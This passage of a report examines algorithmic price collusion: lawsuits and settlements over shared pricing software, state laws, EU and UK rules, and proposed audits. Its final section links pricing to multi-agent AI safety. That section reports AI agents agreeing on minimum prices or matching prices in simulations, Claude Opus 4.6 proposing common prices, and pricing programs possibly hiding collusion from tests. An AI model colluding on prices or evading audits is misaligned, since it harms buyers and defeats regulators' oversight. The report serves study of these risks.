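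The last two readings fit the opinions better. The courts would conflict directly only if they reached different results on the same claim, and their cases involved different claims and alleged facts. They do seem to interpret a high acceptance rate differently. The Third Circuit treated it as a sign of agreement, while the Ninth Circuit observed that a hotel might follow the software's advice out of trust or convenience. A hotel whose software worked well would accept most of its prices with or without an agreement, so the rate is weak evidence without the allegations about shared data.

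The same company supplied GuestRev in Las Vegas and Atlantic City, but only the Atlantic City guests alleged that the program pooled private data from competing hotels. Neither ruling settles whether the program worked differently in the two cities or one group described it more accurately. If the documents in the Atlantic City case show no pooling, the guests there will lose the clearest difference between their case and the Las Vegas one.

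### RealPage and the landlords

The largest dispute is about rents. RealPage is the biggest supplier of rent-setting software for American apartment buildings. The federal government and several states sued it in August 2024 and added six property managers as defendants in January 2025. According to the Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), two of RealPage's programs used confidential data from competing landlords, including rental applications, signed leases, renewal offers and expected occupancy. The Department alleged that landlords had agreed to share this information and to use software that aligned their prices.

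The alleged alignment depended on rules called guardrails as well as data. These rules overrode the programs' normal calculation in ways that tended to push rents up. The Department also alleged that landlords discussed pricing strategies at RealPage's user meetings, and that both they and RealPage knew what the software was designed to do. Such evidence makes section 1 easier to apply here than in a case where programs learn to set high prices without anyone planning it.

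RealPage and the federal government announced a settlement in November 2025, and a judge in North Carolina has since approved it, as WSOC-TV reported. Its main terms are:

- When the software recommends a rent, it may generally use only the landlord's own private data and information open to the public.
- RealPage may train its models on other private data only if the data are at least 12 months old and do not come from active leases.
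- Existing models may not distinguish between areas smaller than a state. If RealPage trains new models on sensitive private data, they may not distinguish between areas within the country at all.
- RealPage may not obstruct landlords who want to reject a recommendation, and each landlord must choose its own settings for accepting prices automatically.
- Limits on price changes must be the same for increases and decreases.
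- A monitor will check compliance for three years, which the Department can extend by up to 18 months.

The rule on symmetrical limits addresses a simple way to push rents up. Suppose a program may raise a rent by at most 5 per cent a week but cut it by at most 1 per cent. After a full increase in one week of strong demand, the rent would take about five weeks of weak demand to come back down, even if the forecasts were perfect.

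The settlement makes exceptions for buildings with too little history of their own. RealPage may fill the gap with private data from another owner's building, but only from a different metropolitan area, and it may not give the same substitute data to two competing owners in one area. The settlement therefore restricts common inputs even when they contain no information about a local rival.

The settlement still allows competing landlords to use the same program. RealPage can apply one method to all of them and let it respond to publicly advertised rents. The settlement ends the exchange of secrets on which the legal case was based, but the simulated sellers in the 2020 experiment reached high prices without any such exchange. It is unknown whether RealPage's programs could do anything similar, and the settlement was not designed to prevent it.

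RealPage admitted no violation. Its lawyer, Stephen Weissman, denied wrongdoing and told National Mortgage Professional that the government had accepted the legality of RealPage's "prior and planned product changes".

Several landlords have also settled. Greystar, which manages more than 820,000 rental units, reached a federal settlement that the court approved in March 2026. Courthouse News reported that it also reached a separate $7 million deal with nine states. LivCor, which Blackstone owns, also agreed to pay nine states $7 million, and a judge entered that judgment in June 2026, according to MLex's *LivCor deal with states approved by US judge in RealPage litigation* (2026). The Justice Department proposed a decree with another large landlord in the third quarter of the year.

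The federal settlement does not end the states' cases. North Carolina's continues, and Morrison Foerster's *Quarterly Cartel Catch-Up* (2026) reports that a federal court let a group of state attorneys general pursue claims against RealPage and three landlords. Koenig's *RealPage And Most Landlords Must Face NJ's Antitrust Claims* (2026) reports that a judge allowed most of New Jersey's claims because the state alleged that all but one of the landlords had largely given up their own pricing decisions. The Ninth Circuit left open a similar question about handing over prices completely.

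Private settlements have narrowed what some states can win. In July 2026, according to Law360's record of the RealPage litigation, a federal judge in Tennessee ruled that the attorneys general of New Jersey, Kentucky, Maryland, Washington and the District of Columbia could not seek damages for residents, because renters' own settlements barred those claims. They could still seek fines and court orders. The following month, the five asked to take part in the approval of another private settlement because they feared it would affect their power to enforce the law.

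### What the Justice Department tells firms

The cases against RealPage and its customers are civil, but price-fixing is also a crime for which people go to prison. In a May 2026 speech, *Old Crime, New Code*, Daniel Glad, who leads the Justice Department's criminal antitrust enforcement, explained when the use of shared pricing software could be criminal. He called the "rim", meaning the agreement among competitors, "the hinge" of the hotel cases. If competitors understand that their private data will help to set each other's prices, and take part on that basis, he said, prosecutors may treat the arrangement as a price-fixing conspiracy.

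Glad also said a large language model might become a hub. Many AI providers train their models on what users type in. If two competitors give the same model confidential data, know that it learns from both, and follow the prices it recommends, the model could carry information between them as a human go-between would. Glad raised this as a question for further thought, not as a theory the Department had decided to use in prosecutions.

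A rule against pricing software that learns from competitors' private data would not cover the language models in the pricing experiments. The sellers in Fish and colleagues' experiments used the same model, but it did not learn from either seller's private data. Two firms could likewise use one model without either learning anything private about the other.

In September 2026, after the Atlantic City ruling, Glad advised companies to "know what data go in, where the outputs go", and to find out whether a tool pools rivals' private information or feeds it back into prices. Morrison Foerster note that Glad was careful not to overstate the ruling, which concerned a civil case at its earliest stage. In a criminal trial, the government would have to prove the agreement beyond reasonable doubt.

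Such an agreement may be easier to prove if it was made through software than if it was made in conversation. Glad pointed out that software leaves logs and time-stamped settings, and that engineers, data scientists and sales staff may all know how a tool works. Any of them could report the agreement. The Department paid its first whistleblower reward, of $1 million, in January 2026 in a case about online car auctions. But logs can help prove an agreement only if somebody made one.

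### Californian petrol and the new state laws

In June 2026 Californian drivers brought a proposed class action against companies including Walmart, Marathon Petroleum, BP and 7-Eleven. The companies together run more than 1,700 filling stations in the state. As PYMNTS reports in *California Consumers Sue Gas Stations Over AI Price Fixing* (2026), the drivers allege that the stations used a program from Kalibrate Fuel Systems that adjusted prices automatically based on shared confidential data. They say this raised prices by up to 22 cents a gallon for petrol and 33 cents for diesel.

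The drivers also estimate that each extra cent a gallon costs Californians about $134 million a year. At 22 cents, the largest alleged increase, the total would be almost $3 billion, but only if every station in the state raised its prices by that much, including those that did not use the program. No court has yet tested any of these figures.

The Californian drivers name a common supplier and claim that it used the stations' private data, details that the German petrol study lacked. If the case gets as far as an exchange of documents, those documents could show how such a program treats competing stations, although the companies may keep much of the material confidential.

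The suit is among the first under AB 325, a California law that took effect on 1 January 2026. The law defines a common pricing algorithm as any method, including software, that two or more people use and that draws on competitor data to influence prices or other commercial terms. It forbids using or distributing such an algorithm as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade, and it forbids coercing someone into adopting the prices the algorithm recommends. The law is therefore narrower than the ban on shared pricing algorithms that PYMNTS describes.

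The first prohibition adds little to existing law, since a conspiracy was already illegal. The second can apply without any agreement between competitors, for example if a supplier punishes customers for overriding its prices. The definition of a common pricing algorithm can cover a program that reads rivals' posted prices, because it is not limited to private data.

AB 325 also makes it easier to bring a case under California's own cartel law. Customers must allege facts that make a conspiracy plausible, but those facts need not tend to exclude the possibility that the firms acted independently. This could help customers who see prices rise together but cannot yet examine the software. AB 325 does not change what they must eventually prove.

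New York's law, which took effect in December 2025, applies only to housing. It forbids landlords from knowingly or recklessly setting rents or other lease terms on the recommendation of software that performs a "coordinating function". Software performs this function if it collects data on rents, vacancies or lease dates from two or more landlords, processes the data, and recommends terms. The law also covers suppliers that help landlords avoid competing.

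A landlord can break this law without any agreement with a rival, which removes the main obstacle in section 1. The law also covers old data and the training of algorithms, both of which the federal RealPage settlement partly allows. RealPage sued in November 2025 to overturn the law, arguing that it restricts speech, including advice based on public information.

### Sellers with separate software

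All of these cases and laws concern a common supplier, shared data or both. None of the lawsuits described here is against sellers whose separate programs learned to set high prices by reacting to each other. The OECD still called that risk hypothetical in 2025.

If the Q-learning programs from the 2020 experiment set prices for two real shops, a customer suing those shops would struggle under either hotel ruling. The shops' prices would be parallel, and both shops would profit from keeping them high. But the shops would have exchanged no private data or assurances and would share no supplier. Their conduct would look like the interdependent pricing that courts already accept from human managers. If the programs punished undercutting, that would explain the high prices but would not show that the shops had agreed on them.

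New York's law would not apply even to landlords if each program gathered public rents separately and no supplier collected data from several landlords. California's definition requires at least two users of the same method, and its prohibitions require a conspiracy or coercion. Two firms that independently bought the same off-the-shelf program might meet the definition, but they would not break the law merely by using it.

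The hardest case would be one in which a manager discovers that the firm's program deters a rival from cutting prices, and leaves it running. Glad argues that intent depends on what people knew and what they did with that knowledge. The manager would know why prices were high and would have chosen to keep them there, but a customer suing under section 1 would still have to show that the rival had agreed to the high prices.

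## Rules and proposals for sellers with separate software

American cartel law requires an agreement, so it is hard to apply to sellers whose separate programs keep prices high by reacting to each other. European law also covers looser coordination, and it can be used against firms that jointly dominate a market without an agreement. Neither American nor European law clearly covers separate pricing programs, and researchers have proposed rules that do not depend on an agreement. Whether these would work depends partly on why prices are high. The programs may punish undercutting, or they may never have tried price cuts that would be profitable.

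### What counts as coordination in Europe

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids competitors to coordinate their prices through an agreement or a *concerted practice*, as Brambilla explains in *Algorithmic Tacit Collusion* (2026). The European Court of Justice defined concerted practice in a 1972 case about dye manufacturers. Firms engage in one if they knowingly cooperate instead of facing the risks of competition, even if they never reach an agreement. Suppose a hotel manager tells a rival what rooms will cost next month, and the rival listens and keeps its own prices up. Neither has promised anything, but their contact removed the uncertainty that would have pushed them to compete. According to Simmons & Simmons' *What's in the new Horizontal BERs and Guidelines?*, the European Commission considers one firm's disclosure enough if the other asked for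 the information or at least accepted it.

In a 1975 case about sugar producers, the Court held that a firm may adapt intelligently to what its competitors do and to what it expects them to do. Without this freedom, a shop could break the law by matching its neighbour's discount. The Court also held that a firm may not contact its competitors, directly or indirectly, to influence their conduct or reveal its own plans. In a 1993 case about wood pulp, it added that parallel prices prove a concerted practice only if nothing else plausibly explains them.

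The Commission applied these rules to software in its 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors. According to Dechert's *New EU Guidelines*, a firm keeps "direction or control" over its pricing algorithm and is responsible for it as it is for its staff. The Commission regards "collusion by code" on prices as typically a cartel, regardless of market conditions. It accepts that firms may feed public data into their software. But the law firm Mills & Reeve notes that it could be collusion if one supplier pools sensitive data in a tool that several competitors use.

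A firm therefore cannot escape liability for a concerted practice by blaming its software. But two firms have probably not engaged in one if their programs only track public prices and respond to them. The firms have had no contact, and the programs do what the Court allows a human manager to do.

### Dominance without an agreement

Article 102 of the same treaty forbids firms to abuse a dominant position. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Article 102* (2026), published in September, independent firms can hold such a position collectively, even without an agreement, if they coordinate tacitly. The Commission looks at four factors:

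- whether the firms can easily reach a common understanding of how to coordinate
- whether they can see if the others keep to it
- whether a credible deterrent stops them from departing from it
- whether competitors or customers outside the group could undermine it

The Commission admits that it has rarely used Article 102 in this way, but writes that algorithms "may lead to more findings of collective dominance". It expects algorithms from platforms or other third parties to help firms coordinate even if their costs or market shares differ. It also expects AI to make opaque markets easier to monitor. Pricing software is therefore evidence on the first two factors, but is not in itself a ground for finding dominance.

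Whether the third factor is met depends on why prices are high. The Commission does not have to prove that anyone retaliated or threatened to, and the prospect of a return to normal competition may be enough of a deterrent. Programs that punish undercutting could meet this standard. A seller that hasn't discovered that a price cut would be profitable is not being deterred. The Q-learning programs that Lopes de Moraes and De Losso tested fall between these cases, because their rivals' reactions made a brief undercut unprofitable but usually left a more profitable strategy available. The Commission could cite the unprofitable undercut as evidence of deterrence, and the firms could cite the more profitable strategy as evidence against it.

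Even a finding of collective dominance would not make the high prices unlawful, since only the abuse of dominance is forbidden. The 2026 guidelines concern abuses that exclude competitors. The Commission applies the same principles of dominance to overcharging buyers, which is a different kind of abuse, but the guidelines contain no test for when a price is excessive. The Court's *United Brands* judgment of 1978 set out a test, under which a price is abusive if the gap between price and cost is excessive and the price is unfair, either in itself or compared with competing products. The comparison with competing products is of little use if their prices are high for the same reason.

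Article 102 has one advantage over Article 101 here. Abuse is an objective concept, so the Commission need not show that anyone intended to distort competition, and a case would not fail merely because no manager had planned the high prices.

### Britain and the OECD

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) warned in *AI and collusion* (2026) that advanced systems told to maximise profit may learn to coordinate "even without human intent to collude". The law firm Osborne Clarke reports in *CMA trains crosshairs on pricing algorithms and AI agents in the UK* (2026) that the CMA has identified four categories of collusion risk and signalled a greater capacity to enforce the law. New guidance also makes businesses fully responsible for how their AI agents treat consumers, with fines of up to 10 per cent of worldwide turnover. But prices that are otherwise lawful remain lawful under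 such a rule.

Under the Enterprise Act 2002, the CMA can also investigate a whole market and impose remedies if features of that market harm competition, even if no firm has broken the law. It could do so whether programs were punishing price cuts or had not learned to make them. The remedies would not be retroactive, so buyers would get no compensation for what they had overpaid.

The OECD has been more tentative about responsibility. *Artificial intelligence and competitive dynamics in downstream markets* (Thiemann, 2025), a note for the organisation, lists the attribution of liability and the implications of AI agents as areas for future research. The Commission has largely answered the question of who is liable by treating software like staff, but it has not said what a firm would be liable for if its program did only what an employee could lawfully do.

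### Banning pricing rules that punish

Joseph Harrington argued in 2018 that the law could directly forbid collusion by software. Courts look for communication between firms because they cannot see a manager's strategy, but an authority can inspect or test a program. Harrington would prohibit pricing rules that sustain high prices by rewarding rivals for charging them and punishing rivals for undercutting. A firm that used such a rule would break the law even without an agreement. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which forbids unfair methods of competition, might already allow such a ban in America.

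Deciding which rules to ban would take research. Harrington suggests having learning programs compete in simulated markets, then looking for properties that appear when prices end up high but not when they are competitive. Researchers would then forbid those properties and rerun the simulations to check that high prices become rarer and competitive prices stay the same.

A ban on any reaction to rivals' prices would be simple but far too broad. *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (2026) warns that blanket bans on algorithms, or on the exchange of information between them, could rule out software that finds competitive prices. Harrington argues that firms benefit from pricing software because it estimates demand, adjusts prices quickly and tailors them to customers. None of this requires influencing what rivals will charge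 later, so a narrower ban might preserve those benefits. But the same behaviour can both provide these benefits and influence rivals' later prices, as when a petrol station quickly matches its neighbour's price cut.

If few programs collude, a test for collusion could accuse more innocent firms than guilty ones. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 programs collude, and that a test catches 90 per cent of them but also flags 10 per cent of the others. It would flag 45 programs correctly and 95 wrongly, so about two-thirds of the accused firms would be innocent.

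The ban would also miss high prices that do not depend on punishment. A program that never tries a lower price, or that cannot see its rivals' prices, complies with it. Conjeaud and colleagues instead favour restricting the data that programs may use, because collusion in their simulations depended strongly on the information the programs had about rivals' prices. This restriction could weaken punishment, but it could also raise prices. Several of the learning programs that cannot punish rivals charge too much because they ignore rivals' prices.

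### Testing programs in simulated markets

Harrington developed the testing part of the proposal with Calvano and colleagues in a *Science* article, *Protecting consumers from collusive prices due to AI* (2020). Authorities would run firms' programs in a controlled market and apply the forced-undercut test from the 2020 experiment. The article lists three signs of collusion: a temporary price war after the cut, prices that follow each other up and down, and a stronger reaction to price cuts than to price rises.

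Later evidence weakens the third sign, because the programs from that experiment start price wars when a rival raises its price as well as when it cuts it. An inspector who relied on a difference between those two reactions might clear the programs of collusion.

Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, raise more general objections. Reading the code is expensive, risks exposing trade secrets and reveals little about a neural network. Simulated tests can cover only a tiny part of the situations a program may face, and a firm could hide collusive behaviour from them, much as Volkswagen's diesel cars passed emissions tests they would have failed on the road. Harrington had suggested reducing the number of tests by varying only rivals' prices, under a representative sample of cost and demand conditions. That doesn't prevent cheating or help with programs that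 behave differently towards unfamiliar rivals.

*Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs* (Eschenbaum and Meylahn, 2026) proposes a test for collusion that requires no data on costs or demand. An authority checks what two frozen programs would charge after every possible pair of prices, and maps where each pair leads. With three possible prices there are nine pairs. If both programs always charge the competitive price, all nine lead straight to it. If they collude but punish deviations only briefly, seven of the nine lead first to a round in which both charge the low price, and then back to the high one. The punishment appears on the map as a bottleneck that most paths pass through.

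In 1,800 pairs of Q-learning programs with 15 prices each, the bottleneck and two related measures had absolute correlations of 0.57 to 0.67 with the profit gain. These measures could help an authority choose which markets to investigate, but the relationship is too weak to prove that a particular pair colluded. The method also misses permanent punishments, because play never returns to the high price after an undercut. Of the 28 equilibria in the three-price market that looked competitive, 27 contained a threat of permanent punishment.

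The test ignores the level of prices, so it also cannot detect high prices that are not sustained by punishment. Two programs that always charge the monopoly price produce the same map as two that always charge the competitive price. A seller could keep undercutting a program of the first kind without retaliation, but if its own program never tried, buyers would keep overpaying and both programs would pass the audit.

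### Checking what a seller could have earned

Hartline, Long and Zhang propose auditing a seller's results instead of its program. The audit checks whether the seller kept passing up prices that would have earned it more, given what its rivals actually charged. Take again the market where sellers have no costs and each sells 10 − 2 × own price + rival's price. If both charge 5, each earns 25 per round, but either could have earned 28.1 by charging 3.75 while the other stayed at 5. The difference of 3.1 is called *regret*. When both charge the competitive price of 3.33, regret is zero.

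The calculation holds the rival's price fixed, so the seller's reason for passing up the extra profit does not affect the result. A seller that would have faced retaliation and one that never tried 3.75 both have a regret of 3.1. The audit would also catch the seller in Arunachaleswaran and colleagues' model that keeps prices high without threats, by choosing its own prices at random.

The audit examines each price separately, which matters when a seller knows something about its customers. In the paper's example, seller 1 has a cost of 0.1 per unit, and its rival always charges 0.66. Buyers value each product at somewhere between 0 and 1, and seller 1 can recognise those who value both at 0.5 or less. It charges them 0.30 and everyone else 0.66. Its average profit per buyer, and what it could have been, work out as follows:

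| Seller 1's prices | Profit per buyer |
|---|---|
| 0.30 for low-value buyers, 0.66 for the rest | 0.178 |
| The best single price for everyone, about 0.52 | 0.177 |
| 0.30 for low-value buyers, 0.60 for the rest | 0.191 |

The seller would pass a test that compared its profit only with what the best single price would have earned. The stricter audit shows that it would have earned more by charging 0.60 whenever it charged 0.66. This audit measures swap regret, and *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) also recommends that regulators require swap regret to shrink towards zero.

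Nobody sees what a seller would have earned at prices it did not charge, so the seller has to experiment. It occasionally picks other prices at random and records how likely it was to pick each one. If it charges 3.75 in a random 5 per cent of rounds, the auditor counts each of those rounds twenty times to estimate the profit from always charging that price. In a later version of the audit (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025, *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*), sellers may avoid some prices, but the auditor assumes the results at those prices would have been as damaging to the seller's case as the data allow. The seller therefore bears the burden of proof and fails the audit if it cannot supply enough evidence.

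If a seller chooses among ten prices no higher than 1 and charges each at least 5 per cent of the time, the 2025 formula requires about 290 million rounds of data to distinguish regret below 0.05 from regret above 0.10 with 95 per cent confidence. That number covers the worst case, and fewer rounds may often be enough. Still, Hartline and colleagues consider the audit better suited to online markets with very frequent sales than to other markets.

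A seller with high prices can pass the audit if the auditor does not know its costs. In the example above, a price of 5 would be a good response to a rival's price of 5 if the seller had a cost of 2.50 per unit, so an auditor who cannot rule out that cost has to let the seller pass. In the 2025 simulations, two Q-learning programs usually settled on prices of 0.60 and 0.65, above the highest-profit equilibrium prices of 0.50 and 0.55. The first seller's estimated regret was 0.012 at its true cost of 0.1, but only 0.003 at an assumed cost of 0.3. With a limit of 0.006, it would fail if the auditor knew its cost and pass if 0.3 seemed plausible. Hartline and colleagues suggest investigating what costs are reasonable in the market and requiring software suppliers to record the costs that sellers enter.

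Sellers that do not collude can also fail the audit. A seller that prices badly will have high regret, but Hartline and colleagues see little harm in failing it, because good learning methods are readily available and a firm gains nothing from a bad one. The slow retailer in Brown and MacKay's account is harder to dismiss. It keeps its price up because its faster rival would respond to any cut. A strict audit holds the rival's price fixed, so the retailer would fail for ordinary competition, although this competition does leave buyers paying more.

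Ordering a firm to ignore its rivals is difficult, as the American judge Stephen Breyer pointed out in 1988. Hartline and colleagues can answer that firms could at least obey such an order, since standard learning methods keep regret low whatever rivals do. But firms would have to give up some foresight that the law has so far allowed them.

### Platforms that reward price cuts

An online platform could make collusion harder without judging any seller's software. *Platform Design When Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms*, by Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest, studies rules that show a seller to more buyers when it cuts its price. In the 2020 experiment's market, a seller that undercuts a rival's monopoly price earns at most 0.41 in that round. If the platform showed buyers only the cheaper product, that seller could charge 1.80 and earn 0.55.

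Patient sellers could still collude under this rule, because a rival that has been undercut can win all the buyers back by undercutting in turn. With a permanent threat, the lowest discount factor that sustains the best collusive price rises only from 0.39 to 0.50. If the sellers did keep colluding at 1.80, buyers would be worse off than with two products at 1.78, because they would pay slightly more and have less choice.

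Johnson and co-authors therefore also study rules that take past prices into account. Under these rules, a seller that cuts its price keeps its advantage for some time, even if a rival responds, so retaliation does less damage. In their simulations with Q-learning programs, prices sometimes fell only under such rules, which treat sellers unequally.

These rules are meant to counter punishment, but they could also help if programs have overlooked profitable price cuts, because a larger reward is easier to discover. This works only while the programs are still experimenting. The simple version resembles Amazon's Buy Box, where resetting rules still raised prices.

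Platforms may not want lower prices, either. If a platform took a fixed percentage of sales revenue in the 2020 market, it would earn about 6 per cent less when both sellers charged 1.47 than when both charged 1.78. Lower prices might attract enough new buyers to make up for the loss. An advantage of the remedy is that a seller penalized by mistake loses some visibility instead of paying a fine.

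### Making firms pay for the result

The *Science* article also suggests holding firms legally responsible for the pricing rules their programs learn, to give firms a reason to monitor them. Firms could then no longer plead ignorance, but a court would still need a way to recognise a collusive rule. The court might find no such rule if prices were high because the programs had overlooked profitable price cuts.

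A stricter law could make firms pay for high prices whatever caused them. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* simulates a regulator that charges language-model sellers for the expected damage to buyers. Over rounds 101 to 300, the regulator imposed penalties mainly when prices stayed above the competitive level, and the penalties shrank as prices came down. The simulated regulator can measure exactly how far prices are above that level. According to the *Science* article, real courts avoid using the competitive price as a benchmark because they would need reliable figures for demand and costs.

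Penalties must also allow for undetected cases. At a price of 1.78 in the 2020 market, each seller earns about 0.10 more per potential buyer than under competition, and its customers overpay by about 0.13. If authorities caught one overcharge in five, damages would have to be roughly four times the overcharge to remove the gain. With penalties that large, errors in estimating the competitive price become expensive for honest firms, whose prices may rise because of a shortage or a rival's decision.

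Some lawyers would still want the law to cover more than collusion. *Dynamic Pricing Algorithms, Consumer Harm, and Regulatory Response* argues that high prices caused by differences in software are in some respects more serious than those caused by collusion, because they can arise in many more markets. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, takes the opposite view in its *Comments to the Competition Bureau of Canada Regarding Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2025). It warns that regulators who treat software as suspicious because it is fast or complex could mistake vigorous competition for misconduct, and notes that automatic price cuts can reduce food waste.

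Overly broad liability could also lead firms to switch off repricing software because they are unsure which prices would bring a penalty. Buyers could then lose savings like those Musolff found on Amazon, where such software at first lowered market prices.

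## What the pricing cases show about harm from several delegated systems

Researchers who study the risks of advanced AI often cite pricing programs as an early example of a wider problem. In their view, AI systems can do harm together even if each one does what its *principal*, the person or firm it acts for, has asked. If they are right, making each system safe by itself would not be enough to prevent such harm. Pricing is probably the best-studied case, but it is also fairly mild, so much of the argument depends on whether anything similar could happen elsewhere.

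### One or many people, one or many systems

Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, classify uses of AI by how many people delegate a task and how many systems they delegate it to. They count an organisation as one person if it acts as a unit. Pricing software can take all four forms:

| | One system | Several systems |
|---|---|---|
| **One firm delegates** | A monopolist lets a program set its prices | A shop uses one program for prices and another for advertising bids |
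| **Several firms delegate** | Competing landlords get rents from one supplier's program | Rival sellers each run their own program |

Critch and Krueger, who are concerned with human extinction, wrote that most technical research on catastrophic risks from AI had dealt with one person delegating to one system. They doubted that this arrangement would last, because once somebody has a powerful system that does what they want, other people will want a share in it, its makers will want to sell copies, and rival research groups will try to build their own.

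Critch and Krueger describe two views of what would follow. Optimists expect people to coordinate the use of their systems by ordinary means, as governments did when they agreed to ban ozone-damaging chemicals, 14 years after scientists discovered the damage. Pessimists point to the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when competing firms' trading programs contributed to a sudden collapse in share prices. Critch and Krueger recommend preparing for the worse case, though they do not choose between the two views.

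Pricing is a difficult case for the optimists because the firms that delegate gain from high prices, and if they coordinated they would form a cartel. Somebody else, such as a government or an online marketplace, has to step in. Each firm can understand, instruct and switch off its own program, the three abilities that Critch and Krueger consider essential to delegation, but this doesn't help because the market price also depends on the rival's program.

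### How safety researchers use the pricing results

The most detailed discussion is in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a report by Lewis Hammond and more than 40 co-authors for the Cooperative AI Foundation. It distinguishes three kinds of failure. In miscoordination, systems with the same goal fail to work together. In conflict, systems with different goals reach a result that could have been better for some and worse for none. In collusion, systems cooperate where people want them to compete. The report calls markets the "quintessential case" of collusion among systems whose interests partly differ. It warns that the speed, scale and complexity of the systems' actions may make such collusion hard for people to notice.

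This definition of collusion is broad, but some of the high prices described earlier still do not fit it. The landlords that Baek and colleagues simulate ignore one another and misjudge demand, so they are hardly cooperating. Hammond and co-authors discuss failures from incompetence separately, and these high prices seem to belong in that category.

They also cite the 2020 experiment to support a stronger claim, that groups of agents could develop dangerous capabilities or "goals that cannot be ascribed to any individual". The experiment does not show this. Each program's goal was its own seller's profit, and high prices served that goal.

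The most direct argument is in *Institutional AI*, where Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) write that collusion arises "not from individual misalignment" but from agents that succeed at goals that ignore everyone else's welfare, and that audits of single agents would miss it. They propose controlling groups of agents from outside, with explicit rules, monitoring, rewards and sanctions. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind mention collusion as a collective behaviour that people may be unable to predict from what they know about each agent. They recommend several layers of safeguards, starting with markets that separate AI agents from the open internet and the real financial system.

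Other papers apply the term "tacit collusion" to different kinds of cases. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) extends it to virtual power plants, which pool many small energy sources. But in its scenario a common supplier provides the pricing algorithm, and its real-world example is the RealPage case, which involves the alleged sharing of landlords' private data. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes three agents that could message each other and raised prices step by step, with one trying a higher price and the others following. According to *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 proposed common prices to its rivals in a simulated vending business run by the company Andon Labs. These cases are good evidence that AI agents may fix prices if they can talk to each other, but they don't show what separate programs do without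 any contact.

Few researchers have studied the general question. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), a review of research on AI safety and AI ethics, found only six papers connecting the two fields on the theme that individual safety does not establish collective safety. This was the rarest theme in the review.

### The claims behind the argument

The argument from pricing to a wider risk rests on five claims:

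1. Each system pursues the goal that its principal set.
2. Nobody plans the joint result, and the systems do not communicate about it.
3. The joint result harms outsiders.
4. Tests of each system alone would not reveal the harm.
5. The same can happen where more is at stake than prices.

In the simulations, each program is designed to pursue its principal's goal, because its only reward is its own seller's profit. Pierucci and colleagues go further and attribute collusion to *successful* optimisation. But most of the trained programs that Lopes de Moraes and De Losso tested were missing a more profitable plan. High prices might disappear with better programs if they depend on such mistakes. That is far from certain, since Fish and colleagues found similar results with GPT-4 and the much more capable GPT-5.2.

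The Q-learning experiments meet the condition that nobody plans or communicates, because the programs can only set prices. It is harder to tell whether language models meet it. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), three to eight agents bought goods at the same wholesale price and resold them, each trying to maximize its own profit. When they had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When Anthropic removed all direct communication, they matched each other's prices to the penny through a public list of offers. Anthropic also calls this collusion, but matching prices are weak evidence of it, because sellers with identical costs would also match each other under full competition, at a price close to cost.

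The claim that outsiders are worse off is the easiest to accept. Buyers in the replicated 2020 market pay about a fifth more than they would under competition, and some who would have bought at the competitive price buy nothing.

*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) gives the claim about testing a mathematical basis. It proves that two agents can each be safe on every input and still form an unsafe system. A simple pricing program that charges whatever its rival charged in the last round illustrates this. Against a rival that charges the competitive price of 1.47, the program charges 1.47 and looks harmless. But two copies that both start at the monopoly price of 1.93 will stay there forever.

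Lopes de Moraes and De Losso reached a similar conclusion about trained programs, whose high prices largely disappeared when either program in a pair faced one it had not trained with. This is a reason not to test a program apart from its actual rivals, but programs can still be tested one at a time. The audit that Hartline and colleagues propose examines a single seller using the prices its rivals actually charged, so it could detect high prices that a test with artificial rivals would miss.

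AI developers do little testing of either kind. In August 2026, Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* reviewed the safety documents that developers publish with new models and found almost no tests of how several agents behave together.

### When the harm serves the people who delegate

A seller has little reason to object when its pricing program earns it more money. On this view, delegation worked for the seller and harmed only the buyers, who delegated nothing. The problem would then be one for competition law, and AI safety research would have nothing to add.

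*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) offers a reply by arguing that a system can be transparent and perform almost perfectly, yet still be misaligned because it serves one group at the expense of others. Whether a system is aligned therefore depends on whose interests count. This argument needs a limit, because a shop that cuts its prices also serves its owner at its rivals' expense, and few people would want software to avoid that. Competition law and economics provide a standard for which harms to outsiders matter in pricing, but other uses of AI may not have one yet.

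A company has every reason to fix a program that damages it, but sellers gain from collusion, so they can't be trusted as readily to prevent it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that because collusion rewards the agents' principals, a shared agreement has to oblige them to use controls. In its example, sellers on an online marketplace must monitor their agents' written reasoning. If an agent reasons its way to tacit collusion, the seller has to report this and withdraw the agent. The marketplace also watches for matching price rises and suspends the sellers involved. This rule could penalize innocent sellers, because a rise in everybody's costs also produces matching price rises.

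Delegation can harm the people who delegate as well as outsiders. In Lee's experiment, four GPT sellers pushed prices so far above the monopoly level that they earned less than under competition. Anthropic found a clearer case when it asked agents to get jobs through a system with limited capacity. With no other way to coordinate, the agents set up programs that sent requests 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117. *Worse Together* (2026) also finds that giving each user a separate agent can worsen results for the whole group. These failures come from congestion and poor coordination, so they are a different problem from collusion.

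### Whether software adds anything new

People colluded tacitly long before they had pricing software. Perhaps software only makes an old problem faster and more widespread.

Even that could matter a great deal. If, to use made-up numbers, managers colluded tacitly in 2 out of 100 markets and software did so in 10, buyers would lose five times as much, even with the same harm in each market. Green and colleagues think that people rarely start colluding without talking at least once, so there may be room for such an increase. The best evidence that one has already happened somewhere is the rise in margins at German petrol stations that seem to have adopted software. But software does not always collude better than people. Klein's programs did no better than people in a similar market, and in the laboratory study of delegation, participants without a program ended up with the highest prices.

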